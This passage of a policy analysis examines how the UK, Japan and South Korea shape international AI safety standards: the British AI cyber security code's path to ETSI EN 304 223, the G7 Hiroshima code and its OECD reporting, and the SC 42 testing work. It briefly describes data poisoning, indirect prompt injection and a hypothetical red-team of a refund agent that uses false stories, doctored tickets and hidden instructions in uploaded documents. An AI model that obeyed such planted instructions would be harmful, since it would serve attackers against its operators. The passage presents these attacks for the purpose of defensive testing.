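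The Hub has since become more international, and in March 2025 it held a global summit in London. While the draft European Standard based on the security code was going through approval, the Hub published an explanation of the standard's purpose and the approval procedure, and later added a note that the standard had passed. Others wrote the standard, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists DSIT, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and several standards bodies among its main contributors, but not the Hub.

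On this evidence, the Hub mainly provides information and brings people together. Someone who trained there may later write a clause in an SC 42 standard, but this influence is almost impossible to trace. BSI has a more direct role because it votes on standards.

### The British vote after Brexit

BSI votes for the United Kingdom in SC 42 and also belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Brexit put BSI's membership of CEN and CENELEC in doubt. In June 2021 the members of both bodies agreed to revise their statutes. In November they confirmed that BSI would remain a member from 1 January 2022 (BSI, 2021). BSI can still run committees, propose new work and apply to hold secretariats, and its experts still contribute to drafts, according to its *Stability for trade and standards making*.

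When CEN and CENELEC (2021) changed their rules, they restated that every member must adopt European Standards word for word and withdraw conflicting national standards. If JTC 21 publishes a European Standard on AI risk management, BSI has to publish the same text as a British Standard, even though the AI Act does not apply in Britain. The standard is voluntary, so a company that sells only to British customers can ignore it, but BSI could not keep a conflicting standard based on American practice in its catalogue. Singapore, Japan and South Korea have no such commitment to any of the three camps.

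EU law also limits the British vote. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI systems, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to The European Files. British experts can help to write them, but under a 2022 regulation only national standards bodies from the European Economic Area, which the United Kingdom has left, can decide on accepting such requests and on the projects that follow. The regulation covers CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and ETSI had to change its procedures to comply. BSI therefore has less say over these standards, which matter most to the AI Act, than over other European standards.

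In principle, British experts who sit on both SC 42 and JTC 21 can take a clause from one committee's draft to solve a problem in the other's. Public accounts of the two committees do not record any particular clause that British experts moved this way. They may have done so out of public view, but the committees can also share texts under the Vienna Agreement without British help. The best-documented British case went through ETSI instead.

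### How a British code became a European Standard

In November 2023, the NCSC published guidelines for secure AI development with the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and nineteen international partners endorsed them. DSIT then drafted a code of practice and asked for comments on it between May and August 2024. Four-fifths of respondents supported the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent.

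The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover the life of a system from design to disposal and address attacks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page. The code does not cover whether a model would help someone build a weapon or whether it treats groups of people unfairly. It still addresses safety in a narrow sense, because it requires developers to test for weaknesses before release, and an attacker who controls a hospital chatbot can hurt patients.

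The government said from the start that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI was convenient because it admits companies, universities and governments as members, so officials could submit their own text. In ISO they would have had to work through BSI.

ETSI's committee on securing AI took less than three months to produce *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published in April as Technical Specification TS 104 223. ETSI then sent the text to Europe's national standards bodies for consultation and a vote under its approval procedure for European Standards. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on the last day.

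| | British code | TS 104 223 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 January 2025 | April 2025 | 8 December 2025 |
| Approved by | UK government | ETSI's committee on securing AI | European national standards bodies |
| Provisions | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Definitions refer to the EU AI Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other documents needed to apply it | None | 21 | None |

TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*, a copy of the press release, confirms that national standards organizations approved the standard by vote. The announcements do not give the vote count or show whether any country objected or how BSI voted. ETSI (2026) issued its press release on 14 January, though the standard had been public since December.

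Estonia and Slovenia already had national versions of the standard by the time of the press release. Estonia's was valid from 31 December, according to the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), and Slovenia published its own on 6 January, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). The remaining national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

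### What changed between the versions

The requirements changed very little. ETSI (2025) advertised the Technical Specification as thirteen core principles that expand into 72 "trackable" ones, but the British code already had 72 provisions. In the code and both ETSI documents, 49 provisions contain "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 use only "should", which marks a recommendation. Independent security testing, for example, was a recommendation in January 2025 and is still one in the European Standard.

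Provision 8.1.2 of the code is typical. It requires developers who share parts of a model to publish a cryptographic hash for each part. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A hospital that downloads a model for sorting X-rays can run the same calculation on its copy and compare the result with the string on the developer's website. If the two match, nobody has altered the file on the way.

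A matching hash shows that the hospital has the file the developer released, but not that the model reads X-rays well. The hashes will still match if an attacker poisoned the training data before release or replaced both the file and the hash on the website.

This provision became 5.2.4-1.2 in the Technical Specification and kept that number in the European Standard. Its wording stayed the same in both, but its status changed. In January 2025 it was advice from one government. Now an Estonian hospital can cite its own national standard when it writes the requirement into a contract, and a supplier who meets the requirement in Estonia can offer the same evidence in Slovenia.

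ETSI did edit the text around the provisions. It changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and removed a reference to guidance from the British data protection regulator. It also added sentences to two definitions to match the code's categories with those of the AI Act, so that a "developer" in the standard can be a "provider" under the Act. The British government had written that international frameworks had no consistent view of the AI life cycle. ETSI replaced this with a note that matches the five phases to ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard. The note connects a British text with an international one inside a European document, which is close to what a broker between ISO and Europe would do, but nothing identifies its author as British.

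One sentence escaped the editors. The European Standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a leftover from the British text.

The largest change between the two ETSI versions is that 21 outside documents are no longer required. The Technical Specification listed them as "normative" references, which in ETSI's terms are necessary for applying it. Eleven came from American agencies, companies or the non-profit MITRE, including NIST's risk framework and a 2023 test version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Read literally, this meant that a software company needed OpenAI's policy to apply a European specification. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European Standard, lists all 21 as informative references, which are not needed for conformance.

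ETSI does not explain the move. Someone may have objected to making Europeans depend on American documents, but routine editing is at least as likely an explanation, because company policies and web pages change without notice and an auditor could hardly check compliance with all 21.

The provisions have been stable, but foreigners may still have influenced them. ETSI reports that the guidelines and the code drew comments from hundreds of organizations and from government departments in more than 20 countries, so most of the bargaining may have happened in 2024, before the first version in the table. Comparing the 2024 draft with the final code would show what the British government changed, but the individual replies would be needed to show who asked for each change.

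### American and Chinese involvement

The European Standard draws partly on American work. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British technology industry's trade association, names the joint guidelines with CISA as one of the standard's two foundations, alongside the code. The reference list also includes American documents. ETSI has mapped the standard to NIST's profile on AI and cyber security and to Singapore's guidelines on securing AI, but these mappings have the same limits as Singapore's own crosswalks.

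China's part is much smaller. None of the 21 references is Chinese, and no Chinese agency endorsed the 2023 guidelines. In 2019 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, the NCSC and three others founded the ETSI industry group on securing AI, which preceded the present committee. Huawei's role in that group does not show that it worked on this text, still less that the Chinese government accepted it. ETSI also mentions help from experts in SC 42 and the ITU, where China is active, but does not give their names or countries. Only European national bodies could vote on the text.

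The United Kingdom therefore brought a text with American roots into a European standards body and clearly determined the content. No second camp has accepted the standard, however. CISA helped write the 2023 guidelines, but no American agency has adopted the European Standard or agreed to accept proof of compliance with it. Federal buyers could change this by accepting a supplier's EN 304 223 assessment in place of an American one.

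### How firmly Europe has accepted it

European acceptance is incomplete. ETSI describes the standard as "positioned to support" the cybersecurity provisions of the AI Act and has published a report mapping its AI security work to the Act. But the Estonian catalogue entry lists no linked EU directive or regulation, and the Commission addressed its 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. A company that meets all 49 requirements gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission accepts the standard for that purpose.

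The standard's lack of a link to EU law may even have helped the British. The Commission had not requested the standard, so the rule that reserves decisions on requested standards for countries in the European Economic Area probably did not apply. British officials could take a leading part in a standard that European companies may follow by choice, but they would have less control over one that gives legal protection.

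JTC 21 could still use the British wording in its own cybersecurity standard. ETSI names the committee's experts among those who helped with EN 304 223, so they know the text. If JTC 21 included the hash provision and the Commission accepted the standard, British content would be part of a standard central to European AI regulation, and anyone could verify this by comparing the two documents.

ETSI's adoption of the British code has also reduced Britain's control over it. The government promised in January 2025 to update its code to mirror the ETSI standard, and techUK expected it to do so soon after the European Standard appeared. The government could still add a stricter provision on independent testing, but its code would then no longer match the ETSI standard, and BSI could not publish the change as a conflicting national standard. Adding the provision to both texts would require European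 agreement.

### Paris and the renamed institute

On 11 February 2025, eleven days after the code came out, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. China and the European Union signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security. The government noted that it had joined other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security, and the prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting the country's credibility on safe and trustworthy AI. A Labour MP told reporters that Britain had little choice but to follow Washington, because American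 AI companies might otherwise stop working with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

The government's objection has some merit, since the declaration set no tests or technical requirements and Britain gave up no safety content by staying out. The MP's explanation is more worrying for a country that wants to be a broker. The British institute tests models owned by American companies and depends largely on those companies' willingness to provide access. If fear of losing that access affected a decision on a non-binding declaration, it could affect decisions on a demanding standard even more. But one MP's anonymous remark is weak evidence of what ministers were thinking.

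Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change and the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was deeply concerned that the AI Security Institute's remit explicitly no longer included bias.

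The new priorities closely match those of the Trump administration. But Britain made the change first, as the Commerce Department did not rename the American institute until June. Britain may have anticipated what the United States would want, or the two governments may have reached the same view separately. The British institute continued its international work, coordinating the network of government testing bodies and supporting the International AI Safety Report. The British government also moved closer to the United States in other ways, including through a technology agreement in September 2025.

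The security code is hard to explain as alignment with the United States. By August 2024, before the American election, DSIT had chosen the code's subject and asked for comments, so its narrow focus cannot be a response to the new administration. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, ETSI published the British text with terms from the EU AI Act added. The February decisions evidently did not stop British officials from working with Europeans on a technical document.

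The US government had little reason to object to that document, however, because it contains nothing about bias or political content. A planned ETSI report, TR 104 159, will be a harder test. It will apply the standard's principles to generative AI, covering deepfakes, copyright and misinformation, and the White House wants misinformation removed from NIST's risk framework. If British experts help to write strong provisions on misinformation and the British government defends them in Washington, that will be the first real evidence of British independence in this field.

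## Japan: the G7 Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

Japan chaired the Group of Seven (G7) in 2023 and used the position to seek common rules for generative AI. The G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union, which takes part in G7 meetings, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The code therefore had the support of both the United States and the European Union, but China had no part in it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich democracies, has since set up a scheme for companies to report publicly on how they follow the code.

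### What developers are supposed to do

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October they announced eleven guiding principles and the code, according to National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles*. In December they included both in a wider policy framework, which also has principles for everyone else who works with AI.

The principles and the code cover the same ground, but the code is more detailed. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions, and these have the most safety content:

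- Action 1: test for risks before and after release, and reduce them.
- Action 2: look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once people are using the system.
- Action 3: publish the results of safety evaluations and red teaming for each significant new release.
- Action 4: share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and researchers.
- Action 6: protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft by outsiders or staff.
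- Action 10: help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate.

The other five concern company policies, the labelling of AI content, research, global problems such as climate change, and data.

Under Action 1, the most detailed, developers should use both their own testers and independent ones, at several points and especially before release. The risks to consider include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, damage to critical infrastructure, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. But the G7 set no minimum amount of testing, named no result that should stop a release, and left each company to decide what an "appropriate" response to a serious weakness is.

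### Room for American pledges and European law

Action 10 illustrates how the G7 accommodated both Washington and Brussels. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes a pledge to work with other companies and standards bodies on a technical framework to "help users distinguish" AI-generated audio and images from those made by people. Action 10 has nearly the same purpose, but under it companies should work on "interoperable international technical standards and frameworks", and the content covered is not limited to audio and images. Action 10 also covers standards for testing methods, cybersecurity policies and public reporting.

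The introduction to the G7 code lets each jurisdiction implement the code's actions in "different ways" and describes them as guidance for use while governments develop more detailed rules. For example, a company that sells an image generator in the United States and Europe could help write an international watermarking standard. In the United States, it could use the standard to keep its promise. European lawmakers could require a label and let companies use the same standard to comply. The company would do the technical work once, but ignoring the standard would have different consequences in each place.

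The American developer Inflection AI said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the White House commitments and would make them operate globally. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that the code builds on existing policies across the G7 and aligns closely with them. This overlap helps explain why both camps accepted the code, but it also makes Japan's own contribution harder to identify. Japan convened and chaired the process, but the final text does not identify who proposed each action, so on this evidence no particular safety clause can be credited to Japan.

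The United States would probably not agree today to the list of risks in Action 1, which includes disinformation. The G7 released the code on the same day that President Biden signed his executive order on AI, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*, but the current administration wants misinformation removed from NIST's framework.

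### How the reporting framework works

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024, and under its presidency the group asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring how companies apply the code (UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) gives the history). The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer and opened the scheme on 7 February 2025. The OECD's rules give this procedure:

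1. The organization checks that it is eligible. It must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.
2. It commits to the code, answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
3. OECD staff confirm where the organization is based, look for unanswered questions and make sure that the links work. They do not check the substance.
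4. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organization, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand".
5. The organization reports again at least every twelve months.

The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content. If one developer had two employees attack its model for an afternoon and another hired an outside firm to do so for six weeks, both could truthfully answer a question about red teaming by writing that they red-team their models before release, and both reports would pass the OECD's checks.

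The OECD can remove an organization from the brand page for giving false information or acting against its own report. Its staff do not examine the answers, so someone else would usually have to discover the problem first.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD introduced version 2.0 of the reporting framework. It has a simpler format, separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI, and takes account of AI agents (OECD, 2026). The lack of checking remains a weakness. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, still describe the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They recommend that reporting frameworks include questions about which risks each company faces and which measures address them.

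The paper's data support the recommendation. Its review of public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies found that 85 per cent of the general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The review covered company documents in general, so it does not measure the quality of the Hiroshima reports, but it suggests that companies leave out serious risks when they can choose what to discuss.

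### Who has reported

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's list contained 60 reports from 44 organizations in eleven countries. None of the organizations was Chinese. The table compares this list with the first 24 organizations to report, which *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) sorted by country.

| Country | Organizations by late November 2025 | Organizations by end of November 2026 | Of these, reported in 2026 |
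|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 44 | 35 |

The "others" are Denmark, Israel and Romania, joined later by India and Luxembourg. Half of the growth came from France, which chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. No organization from the United Kingdom or Singapore has reported.

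Nine organizations reported in 2025 but not in 2026, and all nine had passed the twelve-month limit by the end of November. They included Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks, which had all pledged in May to use the new version. Mistral AI made the same pledge but had not yet filed a report. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, and Meta, one of the largest American ones, are missing from the framework, although they helped to design it.

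Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic filed new reports in 2026, which matters more for safety than the total number of reports. Schwab and colleagues cite the Hiroshima Process as an example of rules aimed at the most advanced AI systems. However, many of the reporting organizations do not build such systems, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a South Korean preparatory school. Their reports may be useful to similar organizations, but they contain little about how to test a frontier model.

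### What the reports contain

The OECD's own review of the first twenty reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was fairly positive. It found that many organizations use red teaming, and that developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Fewer have gone beyond having policies on labelling AI content. Most tell users when AI is involved, but only larger companies are trying out watermarks and similar tools.

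Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about specific models, and one concentrated on models. Readers therefore cannot easily compare companies. Many companies described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

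The wording of the questions was partly to blame, because many covered whether an organization did something but not how. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI. Some large developers could have said much more but mostly pointed to documents on their own websites, which can change after the OECD publishes the report.

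Companies have reasons to prefer this looseness. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from seven Japanese and four American companies that had submitted reports. Some wanted to influence regulators, some to reassure customers, and many said writing the report had improved internal coordination. When the researchers showed a sample ranking of reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part, and that external audits might work better outside the framework.

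They have a point, since a voluntary scheme that embarrasses its participants will lose them. But it makes the reports much less useful as evidence of safety. A buyer in Germany or a regulator in California can read OpenAI's report and still not know how often the company's safeguards fail.

### A bridge between Washington and Brussels?

On paper, Japan has a strong claim to have connected the United States and the European Union. Both accepted the 2023 code, which the European Commission presents on its website as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). American and European companies now answer a common questionnaire. In terms of the four yardsticks, two rival camps had access and accepted a text.

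They have not accepted each other's evidence. The OECD warns that taking part in the reporting framework does not establish compliance with, or equivalence to, any other framework. Anthropic cannot use its Hiroshima report to prove compliance with the EU AI Act, and the report does not certify compliance with the Hiroshima code either. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count good reports in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. If an American agency and a European one both did so, the framework would have a practical effect on both sides of the Atlantic.

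European influence may also have reached American companies without Japanese help. The OECD found that the first reports broadly followed the OECD AI principles and the EU AI Act. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noted that organizations often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. A company that sells in Europe has to study the AI Act whether or not it fills in an OECD questionnaire, so the Hiroshima reports may document the spread of European rules without contributing to it.

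Japan has also worked bilaterally with NIST. In 2024 they published two crosswalks between the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business and NIST's risk framework, one comparing terms and the other comparing the guidance itself. The crosswalks have the same limits as Singapore's tables and give a Japanese company nothing it can use with EU regulators.

Nobody has seriously tested Japan's independence in this work. The government has a technology agreement with the United States and belongs to Pax Silica, but nothing in the Hiroshima code forces Tokyo to choose between Washington and the Europeans. A real test would come if Washington asked to remove disinformation from Action 1 and the Europeans refused.

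### The Friends Group and China

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries and regions that support the spirit of the process, whether or not they belong to the G7. In October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025). By March 2026 it had 66 members, and a related Partners' Community had 38 companies and other organizations (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

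The group's action plan for 2026 is voluntary, and a government can join without adopting the code in law or accepting any test. Thirty-four members, about half the group, attended the meeting in Tokyo that March. Ministers came from Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Indonesia, among others, and an official from Singapore's IMDA led one of the discussions. These Southeast Asian governments also deal with China on technology, so the group gives Japan an audience beyond the usual American allies.

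China is outside the group. *AI Diplomacy*, a page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes Japan's partners in this work as "like-minded countries" and countries from the Global South. The code would also be awkward for China because its introduction rules out AI systems that "undermine democratic values". China also has its own action plan and organization in Shanghai, so it has little reason to join a G7 project late.

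The OECD's eligibility rules are a further obstacle for Chinese companies. China does not belong to the OECD, and it was not one of GPAI's 44 members or one of the two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, that the OECD says joined in February 2026. The only other route to eligibility is through the OECD's Recommendation on AI. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore might qualify, since eligibility depends on where an organization is based, but no such company has reported.

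### Whether an agreement among allies can reach ISO

Defenders of the Japanese approach can reply that rivals do not have to be present at the start, because like-minded countries can agree among themselves, find out what works, and then take the result to a body where China votes. SC 42 is the obvious place, and Action 10 encourages companies to contribute to international standards.

In June 2019, G20 leaders, including China's, endorsed a set of general AI principles at a summit that Japan chaired in Osaka. The set was based on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a mostly Western organization, so Chinese support for it is the best evidence against the claim that Japan cannot reach China. However, the OECD had already written the principles, and endorsing them committed nobody to a method of testing.

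The United Nations provides a weaker example. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the same phrase the G7 had used in its code. China and all the G7 countries were among its 123 co-sponsors. Japan's Foreign Ministry says only that Japan takes an active part in UN discussions on AI, not that it brought China and the G7 together.

SC 42 provides one small piece of evidence, which comes through Singapore. The proposal for Part 8 of the testing series cites a red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that develops methods for evaluating AI. This brings Japanese guidance into a project that Chinese experts can comment on and China's national body can vote on. So far, the guide is only cited in a proposal. If the published specification includes a procedure from the guide, and China adopts the specification as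 a national standard, Japan will have helped bring safety content to China, though Singapore will deserve much of the credit.

Japan also has opportunities within SC 42, where a Japanese convenor leads the working group on use cases, which are descriptions of how organizations apply AI. A use case might describe a camera that stops a factory press when a worker's hand comes too close. The use case can draw attention to the danger, but it does not require anyone to test the camera.

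SC 42's series on AI in safety functions is closer to that problem. A safety function is a part of a machine that prevents harm, such as the automatic stop on the press. Engineers normally want to show how often it will fail, which is difficult when the decision to stop depends on a model that learned from examples. The subject suits Japan, which makes many of the world's industrial robots. But the series would count as Japanese brokerage only if it included clauses that Japanese experts proposed and rival camps accepted. Its planned joint ballot with JTC 21 already gives it a route to European adoption, so Japan's distinctive contribution would have to be gaining Chinese acceptance.

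Moving the Hiroshima code into ISO would be harder than citing a guide. Chinese experts could comment from the first draft, and they would have little reason to keep the language on democratic values. The sections on testing have better prospects. China's safety framework covers misuse and loss of human control, which overlap with risks the code covers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A Japanese proposal limited to methods for testing for those risks would leave out much of what the Europeans wanted in 2023, but it could attract experts from all three camps.

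## South Korea: host of the standards bodies and ally of the United States

South Korea has done much of its work on AI standards in bodies to which China also belongs. In November 2025 ISO and IEC published a testing specification that a Korean researcher had proposed and co-edited. A month later the Korean government hosted a summit of the three main international standards organizations. The summit got more attention, but the specification is better evidence that South Korea influences the content of safety standards. South Korea sends more than half of its chip exports to China, and it relies on the United States for defence and for permission to equip its chip factories in China. These ties give it equally good reasons to stay on good terms with both powers and to leave awkward compromises to others.

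### The summit in Seoul

ISO, IEC and the ITU announced the International AI Standards Summit in October 2024. According to ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024), it was to focus on standards that promote safety, transparency and inclusivity. The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards (KATS), South Korea's national standards body and part of its industry ministry, hosted the summit on 2 and 3 December 2025.

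The number of participants is uncertain. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), a press release from the opening morning, gives more than 300 people from 65 countries, and ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), published a week later, repeats the figure. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), a report to an ITU advisory group, gives about 270 people from 49 countries. The lower figures are probably more reliable, because the ITU reported them after the event, while ISO was announcing expected attendance.

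It is also unclear whether the American and Chinese governments sent anyone. The ITU's report does not list the 49 countries. *AI in the Service of Society Through International Standards*, a participant's account from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, names speakers from Rwanda's ICT ministry, the German testing company TÜV and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, among others. It also mentions Wael Diab, the American who chairs SC 42, but he spoke for the committee, not the US government. Neither document names an American or Chinese official. Some may well have attended, but there is no sign that the two governments negotiated anything in Seoul.

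### What the Seoul Statement commits anyone to

On the first day the three organizations issued the Seoul Statement, in which they made four commitments:

1. to take account of "socio-technical dimensions" when they develop standards, meaning the way AI interacts with people, organizations and society;
2. to deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
3. to strengthen an inclusive community of interested groups that develops and applies AI standards;
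4. to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and other capacity-building.

The first commitment is the most relevant to safety. If a hospital uses an AI model to rank emergency patients by urgency, a narrow test would compare the model's ranking with that of experienced doctors. A socio-technical test would also check whether a tired nurse on a night shift notices when the model is wrong. The Statement contains no such test and no request for one, so a committee like SC 42 would still have to write it.

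The second commitment could widen the list of harms that standards cover. The Global Network Initiative, a human-rights group that took part in the summit, complains in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) that many standards replace rights with words such as "safety" or "trust", or leave the level of protection to local law. Companies can then use the same standard everywhere while people in different countries have different protection. This is a fair objection to the kind of compromise a broker is most likely to reach, in which the camps share a test method and each chooses its own list of harms.

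Only ISO, IEC and the ITU "commit" to anything in the Statement. No government signed it, and it contains no deadlines. The word "safe" appears once, in the introduction, although the organizations listed safety first among the summit's subjects when they announced it.

Little has followed from the Statement so far. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union. In a speech, *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* (2025), its deputy head said it was already putting the Statement into action through its AI convention and its method for assessing risks to human rights, but both existed before the summit. The Global Network Initiative called the Statement an important first step and asked the standards bodies to turn it into concrete standards.

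### Whether Korea shaped the text

The ITU's report mentions KATS only as the host. South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, opened the summit and called the Statement an inspiring blueprint, according to techUK (2025). His presence gave the event political weight but does not show that Korean officials wrote any of the text.

Korea could also have influenced the Statement through ISO's president at the time, Sung Hwan Cho, who is Korean and presented it together with leaders of IEC and the ITU. But his job was to represent all of ISO's members, and the organizations have not said who drafted the text.

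The clearest foreign influence on the Seoul Statement is European. IEC's vice-president, Vimal Mahendru, said that it built on the Council of Europe's framework for AI and human rights. Tech.eu's commentary *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* joked that the rest of the world seemed to have been reading EU white papers. This evidence suggests that South Korea supplied the venue and publicity for a text whose ideas came largely from elsewhere.

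South Korea has hosted similar events before. KATS brought SC 42's plenary to Seoul in April 2024, and in August 2025 it held a conference on AI standards in Incheon for APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States and China. More than 100 officials and experts attended the conference, according to APEC (2025). The international network of AI safety institutes also met in Seoul in 2026. Hosting these events gives Korean officials unusually good access to people from rival countries.

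### A published specification on AI testing

Korean researchers have had more influence on the content of SC 42's testing series. Jeon Jong-hong, principal researcher at the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), proposed Part 2 of the series, the overview of AI testing that ISO and IEC published in November 2025. He edited it with Stuart Reid, technical director of STA Testing Consulting, which ETRI describes as one of its start-ups. The work took about five years, and ETRI calls it the first key international standard on AI testing that South Korea has led in SC 42.

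Part 2 adapts an older series of software testing standards to AI. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a tester can often work out the right answer in advance. An AI model learns from examples, which may be faulty, so Part 2 adds a stage for testing the data and another for testing the trained model. The tester ranks the risks first, then decides how much effort to spend on each stage.

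A hospital that wants to use a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays could apply Part 2 like this:

- **Data quality testing:** check whether the training images include enough women, elderly patients and children.
- **Model testing:** measure how many cases of pneumonia the trained model misses.
- **Bias testing:** compare the misses for different groups of patients.
- **Adversarial testing:** alter some images slightly, on purpose, to see whether the model changes its answer.
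- **Drift testing:** repeat the measurements after the model goes into use, since a new X-ray machine may produce images that the model reads less well.

The last test matters because a system that was safe on the day of its approval can get worse without anyone changing it.

ETRI overstates the legal importance of Part 2. It says the specification creates the verification and certification methods that South Korea's AI law and the EU's AI Act require for risky systems. But no European body had adopted the text when ETRI said this, so following Part 2 gave a company no presumption of conformity. The method may still help a company prepare for a European assessment.

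By the criteria for a broker, Part 2 does well on access, because American, European and Chinese bodies could all comment and vote. South Korea also clearly contributed to its content, at least at the start of the project. However, ETRI does not mention Jeon settling any dispute between camps, and there is no public record of how the American and Chinese national bodies voted.

### The red-teaming project

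Jeon also edits Part 7, on red teaming. Part 7 will apply to all types of AI system, so it could cover agents and image generators that Singapore's Part 8 leaves out. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), its scope includes instructions for reporting findings and advice on when in a system's life to carry out red teaming.

A railway company might use the guidance to test an AI agent that pays refunds to passengers. The testers would first choose an objective, such as finding out whether someone without a ticket can get a refund. They would then choose methods of attack, such as a false story in the chat, a doctored photograph of a ticket, or instructions hidden in an uploaded document. They would record each attempt and its result, and might repeat the tests whenever the company updated the agent.

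Part 7 will contain guidance but no requirements, so an auditor could not fail the railway company for skipping the report. This probably makes agreement easier, but it also postpones the hardest question for the three camps, which is what a company must do after it finds a serious weakness.

| | Part 2: overview of AI testing | Part 7: red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Jeon Jong-hong and Stuart Reid | Jeon Jong-hong |
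| Type of content | Requirements and guidance | Guidance only |
| Stage | Published in November 2025 | Registered project |
| Time taken or planned | About five years | March 2025 to December 2027 |

The dates for Part 7 come from ETRI. In August 2026, DIN still listed the project as an approved work item, which is an early stage. Counted from registration in April 2025, the 36-month limit ends in April 2028, so the project can miss its target by four months without needing an extension. ETRI also plans to work on Part 10, which covers terms and the relations between them, and Part 11, which covers benchmarks.

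### A pact of five standards bodies

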